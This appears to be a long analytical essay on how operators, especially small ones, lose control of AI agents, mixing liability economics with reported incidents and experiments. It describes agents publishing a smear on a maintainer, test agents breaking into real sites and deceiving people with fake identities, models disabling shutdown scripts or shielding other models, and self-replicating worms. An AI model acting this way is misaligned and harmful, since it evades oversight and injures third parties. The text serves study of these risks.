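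*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an online forum, argues against conformity. It lists people who did great good by defying the majority, including Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that society already punishes dissent enough. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, the essay holds that people already understand the dangers and that well-meaning loners matter little. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may favour those who defied the majority, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse merely moved them towards a better balance.

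A reader commenting below the essay points out that the model assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good, a difficulty that matters more for AI operators. The dairy contractors, for example, were trying to cut an electricity bill. An operator who doesn't care about the river can estimate the damage correctly and still go ahead.

### The judgment-proof problem

Liability law is supposed to deter reckless operators by making them pay for the harm they cause, but it works less well on those who cannot pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed the incentives of "judgment-proof" parties, whose assets are too small to cover what a court could order them to pay. For example, someone who owns $30,000 would lose no more from a liability of $100,000 than from one of $30,000.

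Suppose an AI agent runs a chemical store next to a river, and in any year there is a 1% chance of a spill that does $100 million of harm. For $200,000 a year, the operator could maintain independent alarms and a shut-off valve that the agent cannot control, which would cut the chance to 0.1%. The expected harm would fall from $1 million to $100,000 a year, so society would save $900,000 for $200,000. But if the operator has only $1 million in assets, its own expected loss would fall from $10,000 to $1,000, so it would spend $200,000 to save itself $9,000.

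An operator in this position may understand the danger and still find the valve a bad investment. The valve would pay for itself only if the operator had at least about $22 million to lose. Shavell shows more generally that parties with assets below a certain level take no care, and that above it, care rises with wealth.

The legal rule makes some difference. The figures above assume strict liability, under which the operator must pay for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, an operator that has taken proper care owes nothing if there is a spill. Shavell finds that this gives poorer parties a stronger incentive to take care, because doing so removes their liability instead of only making it less likely. In the example, installing the valve would then save the operator the whole $10,000. The valve would pay for itself at $20 million in assets instead of $22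 million, so the change would do little for a firm with $1 million.

The problem depends on the size of the harm relative to the operator's assets. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. By the same reasoning, even the richest AI laboratory is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster. The two dairy contractors may have enough money to pay for a minor fish kill, in which case the law gives them the full incentive to prevent it. The same is probably true of many small environmental accidents.

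Shavell's calculation assumes that victims will find the operator and win in court. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the defendant who cannot pay from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody can find. Someone who runs an agent anonymously on rented servers could well be both. If the victims had only a 50% chance of tracing the owner of the chemical store, the $9,000 saving would fall to $4,500.

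Environmental law already partly addresses this problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe an American fund that pays for clean-up and compensation when a polluter is unidentified or unable to pay. Such a fund is valuable because it gets pollution cleaned up, but it does not make operators install safeguards.

Larger companies can also exploit the problem. *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) examines how companies limit their liability by contracting with nearly insolvent firms. A chemical company might hire a tiny contractor to run its AI system partly because the contractor has nothing for a court to take. According to the paper, this can backfire, since a nearly insolvent contractor takes less care and may create more liability than the company avoids. In the oil industry, companies contracted out less after the *Exxon Valdez* spill increased their liability.

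### Compulsory insurance and liability for developers

One proposed solution is to require potentially dangerous operators to buy insurance. Few poor operators would buy it voluntarily. Without the valve, full cover for the chemical store would cost about $1 million a year even if the insurer made no profit, while going uninsured would cost the operator an expected $10,000 a year. The other 99% of the premium would cover losses the operator could never pay.

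If the law requires insurance and the insurer can check for the valve, installing it cuts the premium from $1 million to $100,000. The operator now saves $900,000 by spending $200,000, which matches the valve's benefit and cost to society.

Shavell observes that insurers can easily verify whether a safety device is present but have more difficulty checking behaviour, such as how well a company trains its staff. An inspector could see whether a safety valve is fitted, but would find it much harder to learn whether anybody reads an AI agent's log. An operator could also show the inspector the original model and switch to an altered one the next day. An insurer that cannot check for care may charge careful and careless operators the same premium. A fully insured operator then has nothing to gain from being careful, and insurance can make the risk worse.

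The insurer would also have to know the probabilities. The $100,000 premium is based on the valve cutting the risk to 0.1%, but nobody has decades of accident records for AI agents in charge of chemical stores. An insurer unsure whether the true risk was 0.1% or 1% might charge ten times too much or refuse cover.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can shut out parties with few assets who ought to be allowed to carry on. In the example, shutting down the AI system is the right result if it is worth less than the $300,000 a year that the valve and the premium cost together. But an insurer that cannot tell careful operators from careless ones may charge both the same, and then the careful university group with its isolated test tank has to close too. Anonymous operators would ignore the requirement, since a downloaded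 model has nothing like the number plates that help make compulsory car insurance work.

Another proposal is to hold the model's developer liable along with the operator. A developer worth $10 billion could pay for the whole spill, so it would have reason to care about the full $900,000. But it could not install the valve, and if it had published the weights, it might not know that the chemical store existed. It could take precautions only before publication, by testing the model, building safeguards that are hard to remove, warning users, or keeping the weights private. If courts made developers pay for every accident, keeping the weights private might be the cheapest option, and careful users would lose the model along with careless ones.

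A negligence rule would be gentler, because a developer could avoid liability by taking reasonable care. Courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable care, and how far a developer should be liable when someone else removes a safeguard. The rule would also have little effect on a developer that is itself poor, or based in a country where victims cannot enforce a judgment.

Holding the owner of the physical site liable may be more useful for environmental accidents. The owner of a chemical store has a fixed address, usually has more money than the person who set up the agent, and can insist on the valve before giving any agent access to the tanks. The oil companies' reaction to *Exxon Valdez* is some evidence that firms reconsider whom they hire when they have to pay for accidents, although oil tankers are an older and better understood danger than AI agents.

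### Hasty deployment in conflict

Courts and insurers have little influence over a government that is losing a war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) covers civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers are not fighting each other. One of its questions is whether such conflicts increase the expected harm from loss of control over AI.

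A government that fears defeat may use an AI system before anyone has tested it properly. If it has lost officials and technicians to the fighting, it may also let AI do their jobs, with access to sensitive information and authority to act without approval. When something goes wrong, outsiders may not find out. If they do, they may be unable to prove that an AI system was responsible, and there may be nobody with both the legal right and the safe access needed to shut it down.

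The mayor of a besieged town whose water engineers are all at the front might have an AI agent run the pumps and the chlorine supply, because the town would otherwise have no clean water. That might be the right decision, but it would leave a dangerous chemical under the control of a system that nobody in the town could correct. The mayor's incentives would also resemble those of Shavell's poor operator, since somebody who may lose everything next week has little reason to pay for protection against an accident next year.

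Kempkey and colleagues describe this as the most speculative of their three hypotheses (the others concern war between great powers and catastrophic terrorism). They do not estimate the size of the effect, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence. Their firmest figures on how technology spreads through armed groups are for drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023. The cartels adopted a cheap tool quickly, but so far human skill, not AI, has passed between conflict zones.

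Kempkey and colleagues also give reasons why conflict might have the opposite effect. Commanders may distrust an unpredictable system because a failure would do so much harm. Safer systems may be no slower or weaker than dangerous ones, in which case commanders in a hurry would have no reason to choose the dangerous ones. AI could help a weak government keep better records and supervise more, and satellite images make it harder to hide what happens in a war zone. Kempkey and colleagues are also unsure whether conflict adds much to the pressure that AI companies already put on one another. The whole argument depends on poorer states and armed groups obtaining systems capable enough to be dangerous, and nobody can predict when they might.

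### Careful small developers and reckless large ones

Having little money gives people less reason to take precautions, but it does not make them reckless. Shavell's model includes only the fear of having to pay, and leaves out conscience, reputation, fear of prison, and a personal interest in the local environment, such as that of a dairy contractor who fishes in the river at risk.

There is little evidence that smaller developers take care. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 published policies on severe risks, including those of Cohere, Naver and G42. These three are not among the leading laboratories, but they are far larger than the firms in the examples above. The common elements include capability levels that call for new precautions, protection against theft of the weights, and conditions for halting deployment. A company that publishes such a policy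 has at least thought about the danger, but it may not follow the policy. We can also learn little from a developer's policy about the people who later use its models.

There is better evidence that wealth does not guarantee caution. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, graded eight large AI companies on their safety practices. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that none scored above the C range or had a convincing plan for controlling systems more intelligent than people. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework, although the reviewers praised Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents. The grades are the judgments of one panel, and the institute that convened it campaigns for stricter controls.

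Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* complains that the leading laboratories decide for themselves whether their models are safe enough to release, and doubts that Anthropic's security was good enough to protect its most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI is one of the richest laboratories in the world, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Large laboratories have people who can investigate an incident, and a reputation and a great deal of money to lose. There are also few enough of them for a regulator to visit. Small operators may be just as careful on average, but there are too many for a regulator to visit them all. If 99% of ten thousand operators took every reasonable precaution, a hundred would still be running agents without adequate safeguards.

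## How operators lose control of the systems they run

An agent without adequate safeguards may do its job for months without trouble. Its operator loses control only when something else goes wrong, and some of these failures require much more ability from the agent than others. An unsupervised agent can do harm with very little skill, but it needs more skill if its operator is trying to switch it off, unless the operator has left it able to change the shutdown mechanism.

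### Broad permissions without supervision

Operators lose control most easily when they give an agent accounts, an internet connection and permission to act without asking, then stop checking on it. Even without a hostile goal, the agent sooner or later makes a bad decision, which takes effect at once because no person reviews it first. The operator could stop the agent at any time but doesn't know there is a reason to.

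In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the free agent program. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected the change. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word attack on him, with obvious factual errors, on its blog. Shambaugh describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of posts that the AI Incident Database has republished. He believes the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

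Shambaugh also collected data on the agent's activity on GitHub, where it submitted its code. According to his follow-up post in the AI Incident Database, the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that period and posted an apology before the period ended, but left the attack online.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes, and set its own reminders to check for replies. They had also told it to keep a blog so they could read about its work instead of getting messages. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont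 ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. After the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to "act more professional". They kept it running for six more days and did not explain why.

A text file set the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to champion free speech and not to back down when it was right. It also told the agent not to be offensive or leak private information. Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks used to get round a model's trained refusals. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator did not know when some of the most combative lines had appeared, so the agent's quarrelsome character may have come from the operator or from the agent's own edits.

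Much of this is unverified. Nobody has confirmed who the operator is, the only activity logs are from GitHub, and the operator could have invented the file, although it largely matches a copy that the agent posted. Shambaugh, who was the target of the attack, gives his own estimate of the odds: 75% that the agent wrote and published it without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. The long, regular activity and the speed of the writing favour the first explanation. But the operator could have sent instructions at any time during the 59 hours, and has an obvious reason to play down their part.

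If the operator's description is accurate, MJ Rathbun was an uncontrolled system for at least part of that time, because it was acting without direction. The situation was still far from a loss of control, since the operator could have shut the agent down and GitHub could have closed its account. The account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to stop the agent.

The operator took one sensible precaution by running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but did nothing for Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and a provider's monitoring would have been less likely to catch the problem. Requiring approval before the agent published anything other than code would probably have prevented the attack, as would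 a timer that stopped the agent each evening until somebody had read what it did that day. The operator left the agent running for six days, which would have been a very long time if it had been adjusting a chlorine pump.

### Badly specified goals

Supervision also fails when the operator is watching for the wrong thing. An agent may follow its instructions literally but in a way the operator never considered. This takes more ability than a simple blunder because the agent has to find the unexpected method.

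Uuk and colleagues use a scale of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system obeys the literal order. Under implicit control, it applies common sense to the order, and under intention-based control, it works out what the person wants. Under delegated control, it acts on its estimate of what people would approve of, without waiting for an order. Literal obedience is dangerous because no order covers everything, but a system with more freedom to interpret its orders has more opportunities to misinterpret them. MJ Rathbun's operator moved a long way towards delegated control by telling it to "respond how you want".

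An agent can also learn the wrong goal in training, even when people have described the right one correctly. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old place. It had learned to go to a location, and nobody could have noticed while the coin was there. An operator who tests an agent only in normal weather, with every sensor working, could miss a wrongly learned goal in the same way.

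### What agents did when tests failed to contain them

Some of the clearest examples of agents finding unexpected routes to a goal come from well-resourced organisations' tests of hacking skills in the summer of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, which suggests that they were pursuing a good score. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July and says that it traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

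Later that month, AISI had a similar problem. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, adds that the agent based the fake accounts on real people. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

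Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of persistence at a difficult task. In some runs, an error in the instructions had also led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the challenge by legitimate means. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

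AISI's figures imply that Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44. These numbers do not reliably show how often each model would misbehave, partly because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

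Constantin describes these events as agents escaping their tests, and mentions two more incidents that OpenAI disclosed on the same day. In one of them, a model broke into a real website. AISI rejects the word "escape" for its own case. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access to measure what they could do at their best, and none of them tried to break out of the isolated machines or attack AISI's other systems. This difference matters for containment. The isolation held, but AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That seems an unlikely explanation for AISI's report, in which a government body admits its own mistakes.

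A small firm's agent won't necessarily behave like Mythos 5. AISI tested leading closed models on hacking tasks that reward unusual persistence, and it had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. An agent told to save electricity has less reason to impersonate anyone, and weaker models may give up where Mythos 5 kept going.

But several of the conditions are ordinary for a small operator. Internet access is often open by default, and few small firms have anybody watching an agent in real time. AISI needed the developers' cooperation to switch off their filters, whereas someone with an open-weight model can remove its safeguards alone. AISI also had security staff, whose general monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the agents began misbehaving. The staff then stopped every run within about an hour. A two-person company without security staff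 would probably have learned of the problem only when somebody complained.

Outsiders prevented much of the potential damage. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. They could have done the same if the agent had belonged to a small firm. Physical equipment has less protection of this kind, because a valve has no maintainer to reject a suspicious instruction.

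AISI's remedies are mostly ordinary precautions. It is restricting which parts of the internet agents can reach, monitoring tests as they run, and checking that tasks can be solved in the intended way. A small operator could give an agent a short list of permitted websites and tell it to stop and report when it gets stuck. Instructions alone are not enough. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on a long task alongside another agent. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model stopped the other agent's program to free some memory, although Fangcun had told it not to interfere. A restriction that prevented the model from doing this would have been better than an instruction.

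### Gradual delegation

People can also lose control of a system that works well. This kind of loss happens only when the system is fairly good, because people would take back the work they had given to a bad one.

Suppose a cooperative of greenhouse growers uses an AI system to recommend how much fertiliser to add to its irrigation water. At first the cooperative's agronomist checks every recommendation. After a year of good ones she approves them unread, so the cooperative removes the approval step and, when she retires, doesn't replace her. It buys software that orders fertiliser based on the system's forecasts, and plants varieties that none of the growers know how to feed without the system. They can still switch it off, but they would lose the crop. If the system has been adding more nitrogen than the plants can absorb, the excess may have been draining into a stream for years before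 anyone able to recognise the problem looks at the figures.

Small organisations may lose control in this passive way sooner, because they have fewer specialists and replacing one saves a larger share of their budget. But their operations are often simple enough for a newcomer to learn in a few weeks, which makes control easier to recover than in a national power grid.

An ordinary precaution is to do the work by hand every so often, perhaps for one week each season. This keeps someone in practice and shows whether the work can still be done by hand. Someone should also be able to explain the system's important decisions in writing. Both precautions cost money every year and have no visible benefit in years when nothing goes wrong, so they are easy to cut.

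There is little direct evidence that operators lose control by delegating too much to AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with three co-authors of one of its studies, Mariami Tkeshelashvili describes loss of control in 2026 as a gradual erosion of human oversight that is already happening. But her examples are of models in research settings that deceived evaluators or modified code to avoid shutdown, which is closer to models resisting control than to people delegating it. Uuk and colleagues' assessment and Bengio and colleagues' chapter on loss of control both leave out delegation. The case for worrying about it therefore depends mostly on reasoning about incentives, which is plausible because people have often handed work to machines and forgotten how to do it.

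### Deliberate release

An operator who deliberately releases a system sets it running and then stops supervising or maintaining it. This requires more of the system than delegation does. Greenhouse growers who delegate to a system still pay the bills, repair the computers and restart the software after a power cut. A released system has to keep running without that help or find someone else to provide it.

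An operator's own precautions are useless here because the operator wants to defeat them. The refusals trained into an open-weight model would also be a weak obstacle. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test its open-weight model V4 Pro, and Concordia published the results in November 2026. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the August version of the model was much safer than the April version, but the improvement depended on safeguards that skilled attackers could get round.

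The remaining precautions are up to other people. A hosting company can close an account that nobody pays for or takes responsibility for, a bank can refuse customers who can't prove who they are, and a platform such as GitHub can remove an abusive user. None of them needs to know that an AI system is involved. These measures don't work if the system runs on a computer that the person releasing it bought and left plugged in, though someone can still find that machine and unplug it.

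None of the incidents described here was a deliberate release. MJ Rathbun's operator came fairly close to one by leaving the agent running for six days after the attack, despite knowing what it had done. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it. If he is right, curiosity is another possible motive for deliberate release, alongside malice and sympathy for AI systems.

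### Resistance to being stopped

An AI model would need considerable ability to resist a determined operator with a well-protected off switch. Models have resisted shutdown in tests so far with much less ability, because the researchers left the switch within the model's reach.

Fangcun's tests of V4.1 Flash included one of this kind, described in Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania*. The model worked through a series of mathematics problems in a simulated computer system. Partway through, it received a warning that doing the next problem would trigger a script that would shut it down. The model disabled the script in 39% of runs when it received only the warning, and in 2.56% when it was also clearly instructed to allow the shutdown.

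The difference suggests that the model was usually trying to finish its work, not to protect itself, and treated the script as another obstacle. Fangcun's researchers caution that the result does not show a conscious attempt to avoid being shut down. They also found that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. Tampering would be a problem for an operator whatever the motive. If the 2.56% rate carried over to ordinary work, an agent that was stopped once a day would tamper with the shutdown about once every 39 days, even after being told not to.

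Other tests have found similar behaviour. Stan reports that V4 Pro also resisted shutdown in some of Concordia's tests, although it showed only limited ability to copy itself or deceive its creators. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that it did so in 40% of the relevant cases when the testers added no guardrails. This figure is second-hand, and it may be close to Fangcun's 39% by coincidence, since the two groups tested different models. Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies whether AI systems resist control, demonstrated the behaviour on a physical robot in February 2026. In Palisade's simulated trials, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it.

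A system might also protect another system. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper in which researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to another model being shut down. All seven acted to preserve the other model, and their methods included deception and disabling the shutdown. These results are a reason not to rely only on one agent to supervise another, as a small firm that can't afford a night shift might be tempted to do.

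The ordinary precaution is to put the off switch where the agent can't change it. In Fangcun's test, the model could edit the script. If the script had been on another machine, or under an account the model had no permission to change, the same behaviour would have had no effect. A physical switch on the power supply is better still, provided the agent isn't also running elsewhere and the equipment it controls fails safely when the agent stops.

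An operator also has to check that the switch is intact. In other tests by Fangcun, the model changed its computer's settings to get round a restriction and then restored them, so an inspection after the task might have found nothing wrong. Many small operators will inspect an agent's work only afterwards, if at all. A log that the agent cannot alter would preserve the evidence, but someone would still have to read it.

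### How strong the evidence is

Uuk and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to judge whether experiments support the fear of loss of control. They identified eight properties that the literature treats as contributing to loss of control, and selected 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. Because some studies bear on more than one property, they assessed 25 pairs of a study and a property.

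Three authors rated every pair on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether an experiment measures the property it claims to, content validity is whether it covers all of that property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They rated each kind "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided when they disagreed. A single rating of "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, a study with at least two ratings of "reasonable" counted as strong evidence for or against the property, and any other study counted as weak evidence. They then combined the studies of each property. "Weakly plausible" means the best evidence is weak and mostly in favour.

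The table shows the results, including what they would have been if the raters had been stricter or more generous. Situational awareness is a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a system's performance is scored.

| Property | Studies for / against | Judgement | Stricter raters | More generous raters |
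|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Self-replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Learning the wrong goal in training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
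| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. They do not calculate an overall risk from the eight properties, because nobody knows how the properties combine or whether having all of them would be enough.

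In one of the two studies of self-preservation, researchers put 16 models in a crisis where the models faced being shut down, and some took harmful steps to prevent it. But in that scenario a model could pursue its goal only by acting harmfully, so the models may have been solving a puzzle or playing a role. Uuk and colleagues rated the study "proceed with caution" on all three kinds of validity.

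The common weakness is external validity, which was not rated "reasonable" for any of the 25 pairs. Better experiments might not fix this, because it would be irresponsible to run a fully realistic test of whether a system can escape human control. The choice of studies may also make the evidence for concern look stronger than it is, since Uuk and colleagues favoured influential papers, and striking positive results attract more attention than negative ones.

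These ratings leave out systems that are merely unpredictable, which also limits how well they apply to small operators. An unsupervised agent probably needs only a modest amount of agency, and none of the other properties in the table, to cause harm by mistake.

Bengio and colleagues, who synthesised existing research with guidance from more than 100 experts, similarly judged that current systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. Models that showed rudimentary forms of these abilities in laboratories usually failed in basic ways or were caught by researchers. Current agents also lost track of long tasks and often could not cope with unexpected obstacles. Expert opinion still ranged from dismissing the danger to considering human extinction plausible.

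The two assessments differ on situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues tend to doubt that models have it, largely because a model that seems to recognise a test may only have memorised a public one. Bengio and colleagues think leading models are beginning to show it reliably. Their evidence is somewhat newer, and Fangcun's experience with V4.1 Flash is consistent with their view. If they are right, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Bad behaviour might also be weaker evidence of danger, because a model that recognises an artificial scenario may only be doing what the scenario seems to call for.

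In 2026, AISI's agents deceived real people on the live internet without being told to, which none of the 19 studies could show. This answers some of the doubts about external validity, although AISI still cannot say whether the agent always understood that it was dealing with the real world. Under Uuk and colleagues' rules, the incident could raise agency to "highly plausible" if someone scored it as a strong study. The same rules would keep strategic deception at "weakly plausible", because one study of models from 2025 or earlier found evidence against it. That would be too cautious, since an older model's failure to deceive is weak evidence of what Mythos 5 can do.

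The incidents also make agents look more persistent than Bengio and colleagues described, but a long period of activity does not always show persistence. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours consisted of many short jobs that its reminders set off one after another. The agent began each session by reading its own notes, so it did not need a plan that lasted 59 hours. AISI's main case is stronger evidence of persistence, because the agent there kept working towards one goal, adapted when people challenged it and considered taking on a new identity.

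There is much less reason to revise the judgement that current systems cannot stay outside everyone's control. AISI's agents failed at their most serious attempts, and AISI stopped them within an hour of noticing. MJ Rathbun stopped after its target asked it to. By the standard of Stix and colleagues, both cases are deviations, with harm far below that of a national event.

Known incidents are also a poor guide to how often small operators lose control. OpenAI and AISI had people who could reconstruct what their agents did, and chose to publish the results. The MJ Rathbun case became public because the agent's target understood such software, wrote about the attack the same day and knew how to ask for forensic help. If an agent quietly mismanaged a pump for a month, the problem would probably be recorded as an equipment fault.

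Any of these failures would become a loss of control only if the system kept running after its operator, its host and anyone else with access had tried to stop it. In every test of resistance described above, the model was protecting a process on a machine the testers controlled, and they could have ended that process by switching off the machine.

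## How a system could copy itself and keep running without its operator

An agent that runs only on its operator's rented server stops when the hosting company closes the account. Equipment it controlled may stay as the agent left it, but the agent can do nothing more. If the agent can copy itself to another machine that it pays for or takes over, it can keep running after the company closes the account. People then have to search for a program whose location nobody recorded, and it may start again elsewhere in the meantime.

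A system self-replicates when it installs a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. This would make the search even harder, and it would let one careless operator's mistake spread to people who had been careful, much as Thomas Austin's rabbits spread beyond his land.

### What persistence requires

To persist, a system needs somewhere to run, a way to pay for it or spread elsewhere, and the ability to survive attempts to remove it. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tests that cover obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing the model on a new machine, and staying there for a long time. They concluded that none of the five leading models they tested was yet a credible threat, although the models passed many of the individual tests.

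One of these steps is trivial when a model's weights are published, because a copy can download them from a public website. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) points out that a group of agents could also grow without copying any weights, by using stolen accounts with AI providers or recruiting agents that are already running.

Renting hardware honestly is not very expensive. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data-centre graphics card used for its smaller models rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $720 to $1,440 for 30 days. But the agent would need a steady income and an account in somebody's name. If the dairy agent was paying for its server with its owners' card, the owners could have stopped it by cancelling the card. In the main experiments on self-replication, the agents don't pay for hardware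 because they take over machines that belong to someone else.

### Copying to a vulnerable machine

In early experiments, the agent had direct access to the copy's destination and did not have to break in. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues disputed assessments by OpenAI and Google DeepMind that their own models posed minimal risk of self-replication. According to Air and colleagues, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself with such access in 70% of the Pan group's trials.

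Air and colleagues, who did most of this work for Palisade Research, added a break-in to the test. In each run, the agent ran on one machine, and a second machine hosted a website with a single deliberate security flaw. They instructed the agent to break into the second machine and install a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

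| Agent | Released | Model it installed | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2026 | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
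| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on one graphics card, did as well as GPT-5.4 when refusals were excluded. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 27% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 15%. For an open-weight model, the success rate that excludes refusals is probably the better guide, since an operator can train the refusals away.

The 81% for Opus 4.6 measures how often it installed an open-weight model, not how often it copied itself, because the closed models had no access to their own weights. Any further copying would have depended on the installed model, Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 19% of runs.

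Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make copies. When they started Qwen3.5-122B from a machine that an earlier agent had set up, it succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third. These targets had different flaws, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean that the copies were worse than the original. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received one instruction on a rented machine in Canada and spread through the United States and Finland to India, making three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

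### Spreading through a simulated company

A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. The WannaCry worm of 2017, which used no AI, reached hundreds of thousands of machines within days by using flaws its makers had chosen in advance. Owners could stop it by fixing those flaws. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that instead used an open-weight model to work out a different attack for each machine.

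The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including office computers, servers, household devices and one imitation industrial sensor. On average, it found the planted flaw on 31.3 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The paper also gives the share of the network exploited as 73.8%, but the correct figure is 70%, because the paper divided by the 31.3 machines where the worm had found the flaw instead of all 33.

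Accounts of the worm's success rate per attempt differ because Guan and colleagues calculated it in two ways. The worm broke in on 44% of all attempts, a figure that gives more weight to difficult machines because the worm attacked them repeatedly. When the researchers averaged the success rates for each machine, they got 52% for known software flaws and 55% for more general weaknesses such as bad passwords. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, uses about 53%, which seems to come from these averages, and estimates that 37% of attacks succeeded from start to finish. The 44% figure better measures how often a single attempt works. Once inside, the worm started a copy 88% of the time, using installation tools the researchers had written for it.

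In the main runs, the worm copied its software but not the model. The researchers had 30 graphics cards for 15 simultaneous runs, so every copy sent its requests to a shared pool of models outside the simulated company. They tested separately whether the worm could copy the model, using the five machines meant to represent computers with graphics cards, and gave it the passwords. It set up a working local model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts (69%).

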